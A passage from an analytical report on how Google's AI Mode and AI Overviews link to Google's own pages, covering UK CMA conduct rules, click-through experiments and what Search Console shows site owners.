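The first, of 3 June 2026, is the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026). It obliges Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their content in generative AI and to explain how it uses that content. Google has nine months to comply, according to V2 Radio's *Google search given nine months to implement UK conduct requirement*. That puts the deadline in early March 2027.

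The second rule is more relevant to self-citation. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), published on 17 June, requires Google to use objective and non-discriminatory criteria for its unpaid results, including those in AI answers. Google must apply the same criteria to its own content as to comparable content from others. It has six months, until about 17 December 2026, to implement this.

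This could make a link to a Business Profile easier to challenge in the UK than in the EU, because a complainant wouldn't first have to prove that profiles are a separate service under the EU's definition of a search engine. The question would be whether Google judged its profile and, say, a Tripadvisor page by the same standards. Links to Google's search pages remain hard to challenge, because it is unclear what outside content to compare them with. A page of Bing results is the closest equivalent, but a publisher would probably want Google to link to an article instead.

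Google's duty to treat its own services like those of others doesn't fully apply to a new feature for up to six months after launch, while Google works out where the feature should rank. Improvements to existing features get this exception only with the CMA's approval. AI Mode had links to search pages by February 2026, so Google would find it hard to present them as new in December.

Google must also give 15 business days' notice of a change to its ranking criteria that may cause significant shifts and that it can explain. The period is 30 business days if publishers can respond by adjusting their websites. If the rule had already been in force, Google might have had to give notice of the sudden growth in search-page links, although it could argue that this was a matter of design, not ranking criteria.

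During the CMA's consultation, Google offered to publish an explanation of how it presents search results fairly in AI Overviews and AI Mode. That explanation could show when AI Mode cites a Google page instead of an outside one. The CMA has not yet introduced separate rules on the fair treatment of specialised search services, such as travel and comparison sites, but it lists such rules as a possible next step.

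### Have regulators used self-citation data?

None of the public statements about these cases relies on figures for how often AI answers link to Google. The Commission's press release on the July fine contains none. The European Publishers Council cites estimates of lost clicks and of how often AI Overviews appear, and the French groups' statement has no traffic figures. The CMA's decision on fair ranking responds to publishers' concerns about unfair rankings, unexplained changes, effects on other markets and poor handling of complaints.

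SE Ranking's 17.42% figure would not be enough to prove self-preferencing, because it combines search pages with Business Profiles and includes subjects where Google has no competing service. A regulator would need to look at answers where AI Mode could have cited any of several similar pages. For a hotel, these might be its Business Profile, Tripadvisor page and Booking.com listing.

The Hotelrank study comes closer to this, since it found that links attached to hotels led far more often to Business Profiles than to online travel agencies. But a Business Profile may sometimes be the better page for the question, such as when someone wants a telephone number. The regulator would need to compare European or British answers to the same kind of question and check whether Google applied the same standards to each page.

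## Do these links cost other websites visits?

Links from AI Mode to google.com probably take some visits away from other websites, but none of the available studies measures how many. SE Ranking counted links, not clicks. Two experiments from 2026 show that people visit fewer outside websites when they search with AI Mode, but neither separates the effect of links to Google from the effect of answers that leave people no reason to click.

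### From a link to a lost visit

A link to google.com costs another website a visit only if all of the following are true:

1. The user would have clicked on a link at that point in the answer.
2. AI Mode would otherwise have linked to an outside website there.
3. The user does not go on to an outside website from the Google page that opens.

The experiments bear mainly on the first condition, because they show how often people click through from AI Mode to outside websites.

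Whether a link to Google replaced a link to another website is hard to test from outside Google, since an answer doesn't show which link it would otherwise have had. If AI Mode would have left a hotel's name as plain text, linking that name to a Google search doesn't take a visit from any website. It could add one if the user picks a website from the results. Outside links per keyword grew between SE Ranking's two samples, so many of the links to Google were probably additions rather than replacements.

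As for the third, none of the studies tracks what users do after they open the search panel or the Business Profile. A page of search results has many links to other websites, so users can still reach one from there. With a Business Profile, the business may lose a website visit but still gain a customer who phones or walks in. A review site that AI Mode could have linked to instead of the profile doesn't benefit.

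### Two experiments with AI Mode

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 American Chrome users install a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. They collected the data between 7 January and 10 February 2026, just before SE Ranking's second sample. They randomly assigned the users to three groups: 396 used ordinary Google Search, 374 had AI Overviews hidden by the extension, and 295 had every search redirected to AI Mode.

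| | Ordinary Search | AI Overviews hidden | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per 100 searches | 52 | 64 | 36 |
| Searches without such a click | 60% | 50% | 70% |

People in the AI Mode group made almost a third fewer clicks to outside websites than people with ordinary Search. Agarwal and Sen call this result exploratory, because many people in the group uninstalled the extension or added another to get around it. Those who stayed may have been unusually happy with AI answers, which would exaggerate the fall in clicks. However, Agarwal and Sen also counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search and credited it with every click, even if the user had asked several separate questions, which would understate the fall.

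The second experiment, by Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and colleagues, had 1,100 participants and an analysis plan registered in advance. Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research*, reports that the proportion of searches that led to an outside website fell by 18.8 percentage points with AI Mode alone and rose by 8.8 points with all AI features removed. Lazuk also reports that news sites, Reddit and Wikipedia all received fewer clicks from AI Mode. According to Dobler (2026), in *Studie*, the participants used only AI Mode for one week.

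The two experiments had similar results for removing AI features, with increases of 10 and 8.8 points. Their results for AI Mode differ more, with a fall of 10 points in Agarwal and Sen's figures and 18.8 in Wang's. The dropouts and the treatment of conversations could account for much of that gap. If Wang's participants clicked through on about 40% of ordinary searches, as Agarwal and Sen's did, a fall of 18.8 points would mean that AI Mode cut the share of searches with a click-through by nearly half.

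Both experiments forced people to use AI Mode for every search, including those for a website they already had in mind. Wang's participants complained that specific websites were hard to reach, and their use of rival search engines rose by 11.2 points. When people choose AI Mode for long questions and use ordinary Search for the rest, websites may lose fewer visits than these averages suggest.

In user tests with set tasks, how much people clicked depended heavily on their purpose. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Mode sends traffic on 69% of transactional queries* describes a test in which people had to choose doctors, dentists and other services. An earlier usability study by Growth Memo, a newsletter about search marketing, also found that people clicked mostly for transactions. Business Profiles are common for local services, so the 69% suggests that a profile often doesn't stop people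 from visiting a website. But people who have to complete a task in a test may click more than they would at home.

### Clicks that stay on Google

Agarwal and Sen also counted clicks that led to another part of Google, such as the image and news tabs or a suggested search. This count is the closest any of the studies comes to measuring clicks on self-citations. The category probably includes the search-page links in AI Overviews, which work like suggested searches.

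When an AI Overview appeared, people made 38 outside clicks per 100 searches, compared with 61 when the extension hid it. Clicks within Google were 12 per 100 searches with the Overview and 10 without it. If most of the missing outside clicks had gone to Google links, clicks within Google should have risen by far more than two. Most people who didn't visit a website apparently clicked on nothing.

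Agarwal and Sen acknowledge that their estimate is imprecise, and hiding the AI Overview may have led some people to use other Google features instead. The estimate also covers only AI Overviews, not AI Mode, where links to Google could matter more because no list of ordinary results appears below the answer.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It analyses a month of browsing by a Pew Research Center panel of 900 American adults. They clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in only about 1% of visits to pages with an overview. Replacing some of those sources with links to Google could therefore have taken very few visits from other websites. The larger loss was in clicks on the ordinary results below the overview.

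Links to search pages could also increase the number of searches. Agarwal and Sen found no clear difference between the groups. The ordinary group averaged 98 searches over two weeks, and the group without AI Overviews averaged about five fewer. The margin of error was roughly 17 searches either way, so the links may still have prompted some additional searches.

A much larger data set does contain more repeat searches. The research company SparkToro examined searches from January to April 2026, and Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* reports that the proportion leading to another Google search had risen by 7.2 percentage points. The rise could come from people using search-page links or from people retyping queries because the first answer was poor.

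### How many visits could be at stake?

Agarwal and Sen recorded 36 clicks to outside websites per 100 AI Mode searches. Google's share of the links was 17.42%, so if people click on links to google.com as readily as on other links, there would also have been roughly eight clicks to google.com. Ordinary Search produced 16 more outside clicks per 100 searches than AI Mode. Even if all eight clicks to google.com had replaced visits to other websites, links to Google would account for only about half of that difference.

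The true number could be higher, because in June 2025 nearly all google.com links were in the text, where readers are more likely to notice them. It could also be much lower, because Google's links often come in lists, and someone who sees eight restaurants won't open all eight profiles. Some people who open a page of search results will also go on to an outside website.

The effect on the web as a whole also depends on how much people use AI Mode. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's data for October 2026. Prompts per session had more than doubled since January.

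SparkToro found a far smaller share, with only 0.34% of searches moving into AI Mode between January and April. That figure covers people who switch from ordinary Search, so it would miss anyone who opens AI Mode directly. Similarweb may count each follow-up question as a search, in which case longer conversations would raise AI Mode's share even without new users. Use of AI Mode also grew between spring and October, which accounts for part of the difference.

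If AI Mode accounts for 6.8% of Google searches, eight clicks to google.com per 100 AI Mode searches would amount to about one per 200 Google searches. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews reduced clicks to other websites by about 12 per 100 searches, more than 20 times as many. Publishers therefore currently lose far more visits to AI Overviews than to AI Mode's links to Google. The figures come from different samples and dates, but the gap is too wide for those differences to change which loss is larger.

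Some well-known losses also came too early for AI Mode to have caused them. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's visits from unpaid search results fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. AI Mode opened to the American public in May 2025.

### Click-through rates under AI Overviews

SEO companies usually measure a page's click-through rate, which is the number of clicks on the page divided by the number of times it appeared in Google's results. Wang's experiment instead used the term for the proportion of searches that led to any outside website, so the percentages below aren't comparable with the 18.8 points.

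Ahrefs' *New Research* (2026) estimates that top-ranking pages lose 58% of their clicks when an AI Overview appears, up from 34.5% in an earlier version of the study. Pages in second place lost about half of their clicks, and pages in tenth place nearly 20%. Ahrefs compared desktop click-through rates in December 2023, before AI Overviews existed, with those in December 2025, using 150,000 keywords with AI Overviews and 150,000 informational keywords without them.

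Ahrefs concludes that out of every 100 clicks that once went to these websites, Google "now keeps 58", but the data don't show that because the study doesn't measure where people went. A person who reads the summary and closes the browser, for example, hasn't clicked on anything at Google either.

Ahrefs's choice of December 2025 for its second measurement also matters, because the click-through rate on searches with an AI Overview was then at its lowest in Seer Interactive's data. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) covered 53 brands and 5.47 million search queries. The brands' average rate on these searches fell from 3.2% in January 2025 to 1.3% that December, then recovered to 2.4% by February 2026.

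The recovery is based on two months of data and may not have lasted. In November, Search Engine Land reported on another study, which found that the click-through rate of Google's first result had fallen by 44% in 2026. Seer Interactive also labelled each query by whether it had an AI Overview in the most recent check and applied that label to every earlier month, so some searches counted as having one in early 2025 may not have had one at the time.

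Seer Interactive's most useful comparison here is between brands with and without a link in the AI Overview. For informational searches, it gives these numbers of clicks per million appearances in the results:

| Search results page | Clicks |
|---|---|
| No AI Overview | About 33,500 |
| AI Overview with a link to the brand | 20,743 |
| AI Overview without a link to the brand | 9,445 |

If the links caused the whole difference between the last two rows, each would bring more than one extra click per 100 appearances. That is as many as Pew's panel made on all the sources in an AI Overview combined. The brands that Google links to are probably also better known or rank higher, so they would get more clicks even without the link. A direct link probably brings some extra clicks, but fewer than the table suggests.

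Studies of single websites give mixed results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites an estimate that AI Overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) finds that AI Overviews increased activity in Reddit discussions of personal experience relative to other discussions, and that most of this advantage disappeared after AI Mode's worldwide launch in August 2025. The Reddit study doesn't measure clicks from Google, but it suggests the two features can affect the same website differently.

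### Google's claim about better clicks

Google says that its AI features help websites. In July 2025, PPC Land reported that Liz Reid, the head of Search, had described clicks from AI Overviews as "higher-quality clicks", from people who are more ready to buy and who stay longer. In Wang and colleagues' summary, the broader argument is that AI features complement websites and have kept total visits from Google steady. Google has also dismissed Pew's findings as the product of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

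Google could support these claims better than anyone, because it can see which results people click and how soon they come back. PPC Land and Lazuk's summary both describe Google's position, but neither includes data on either.

Agarwal and Sen tested the claim about quality in a revised version of their paper, which PPC Land describes. They checked how often people used the back button to return to the search results, how often they left a page within ten seconds, and how long they stayed. None of these differed meaningfully between people who saw AI Overviews and people who did not. The visits that AI Overviews prevented were apparently about as good as the ones that remained. But they did not measure purchases, so Reid could still be right that the remaining visitors are more likely to buy.

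The claim about total visits is harder to judge. If AI features led people to search much more, websites could receive as many visits as before even with fewer clicks per search. Neither experiment found such an increase. AI Overviews did not clearly change the number of searches, and Wang's participants had fewer but longer search sessions with AI Mode. But the experiments lasted only a few weeks, which may be too short for new habits to form. Total visits could also stay steady because Google gains users.

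Montti (2026), in *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks*, asks whether Google is lying about AI search, and cites a study of over 1,000 users who clicked less and disliked the result. Both experiments fit that description. In Agarwal and Sen's, the AI Mode group was less satisfied with Google, by 1.14 points on a five-point scale. The experiments are good evidence that AI Mode sends people to websites less often than ordinary Search does. They don't show that Google's statement about total visits is false, let alone that Google knows it is false.

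The quality of the visits a website receives doesn't show how many people a link to google.com diverted from it, so better clicks would not resolve the complaint about self-citation.

### What Search Console can show

Site owners have only recently been able to see how many clicks they get from AI answers. By the end of August 2026, all websites had access to a Search Console report showing how often their links appeared in AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Search Engine Journal. On 1 December, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google had added clicks and click-through rates.

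*Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) describes an early check of ten sites. Their combined click-through rate from the two AI features was less than half their rate in ordinary web results.

Ten sites are too few for a general estimate, and long lists of links partly explain a low click rate. SE Ranking found about 16 outside links per AI Mode keyword in February. If 100 searches produce 36 outside clicks, each link gets a little over two clicks per 100 appearances. On an ordinary page with seven to ten results and 52 clicks per 100 searches, each result gets five to seven. An AI Mode rate below half the ordinary rate is therefore about what one would expect, whether or not AI Mode links to Google.

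Search Console reports only on the owner's website, so it cannot show how often AI Mode linked to google.com instead or how many people followed those links. A hotel's owner may see that AI Mode links to the hotel's site less often than before, but has to check AI Mode's answers to find out whether a Business Profile has replaced the link.

The new figures would be more useful alongside a record of those answers. An owner could then compare how many clicks a site receives from searches where AI Mode links the business's name to the site and from similar searches where the name leads to Google. But someone may open a search panel and then choose the site from the results. Unless Google explains whether it counts that visit under AI Mode or ordinary Search, the comparison could overstate the loss.

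### What site owners should do

Keeping a Business Profile accurate is the best-supported advice. Deda recommends complete, consistent information and more customer reviews, and more than a third of AI Mode's links to google.com led to these profiles in February. A business can lose customers through a wrong telephone number or outdated opening hours, whether or not they would have visited its website. Deda also says that a well-optimised profile is more likely to appear in AI answers. This is plausible, but the report contains no test of it.

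The same reasoning applies to product data. Growth Memo found that product previews in AI Mode work like small product pages, so a shopper may compare prices and features without opening the shop's website. Maintaining product data or a profile doesn't require a paid tracking tool.

Seer Interactive advises site owners to look at clicks and appearances separately, which they can do in Search Console, before worrying about a falling click-through rate. In its own data, the click-through rate of brands with links in AI Overviews fell from 2.52% to 1.21% between September and October 2025, while their clicks rose slightly, from 398,798 to 400,271. The rate fell because the brands appeared about twice as often.

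Search Engine Journal recommends focusing less on click-through rates and more on brand mentions, time on the site and conversions (purchases, bookings or other actions the site's owner wants visitors to take). Conversions are a sensible measure for most businesses, and owners can also use them to check whether fewer visits from Google have meant fewer customers.

The case for tracking unlinked mentions is weaker. Deda argues that a mention builds awareness and trust even if nobody clicks, and recommends SE Ranking's AI Mode Tracker to count mentions. Growth Memo gives this some support, since its participants judged brands directly from AI Mode's text. But Deda offers no evidence that more mentions lead to more sales, or that customers of the tracker do better than other businesses. Two of Deda's three recommendations involve the tracker. Ahrefs likewise follows its finding about lost clicks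 by advising readers to monitor their visibility in AI answers and mentioning its own software.

A tracker may still be worth paying for if a business needs regular figures, because AI Mode's answers change too much for a few manual searches to be reliable. A small business could first check for free whether AI Mode describes it correctly.

Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, reports on a site that opted out of Google's AI features to measure the clicks it had been getting from them. Its ordinary listings may have gained some clicks in return, and one site can't show what would happen to others. But a loss of up to a fifth of all clicks is reason enough for owners considering an opt-out to try it on a limited scale first, where Google's settings allow it.
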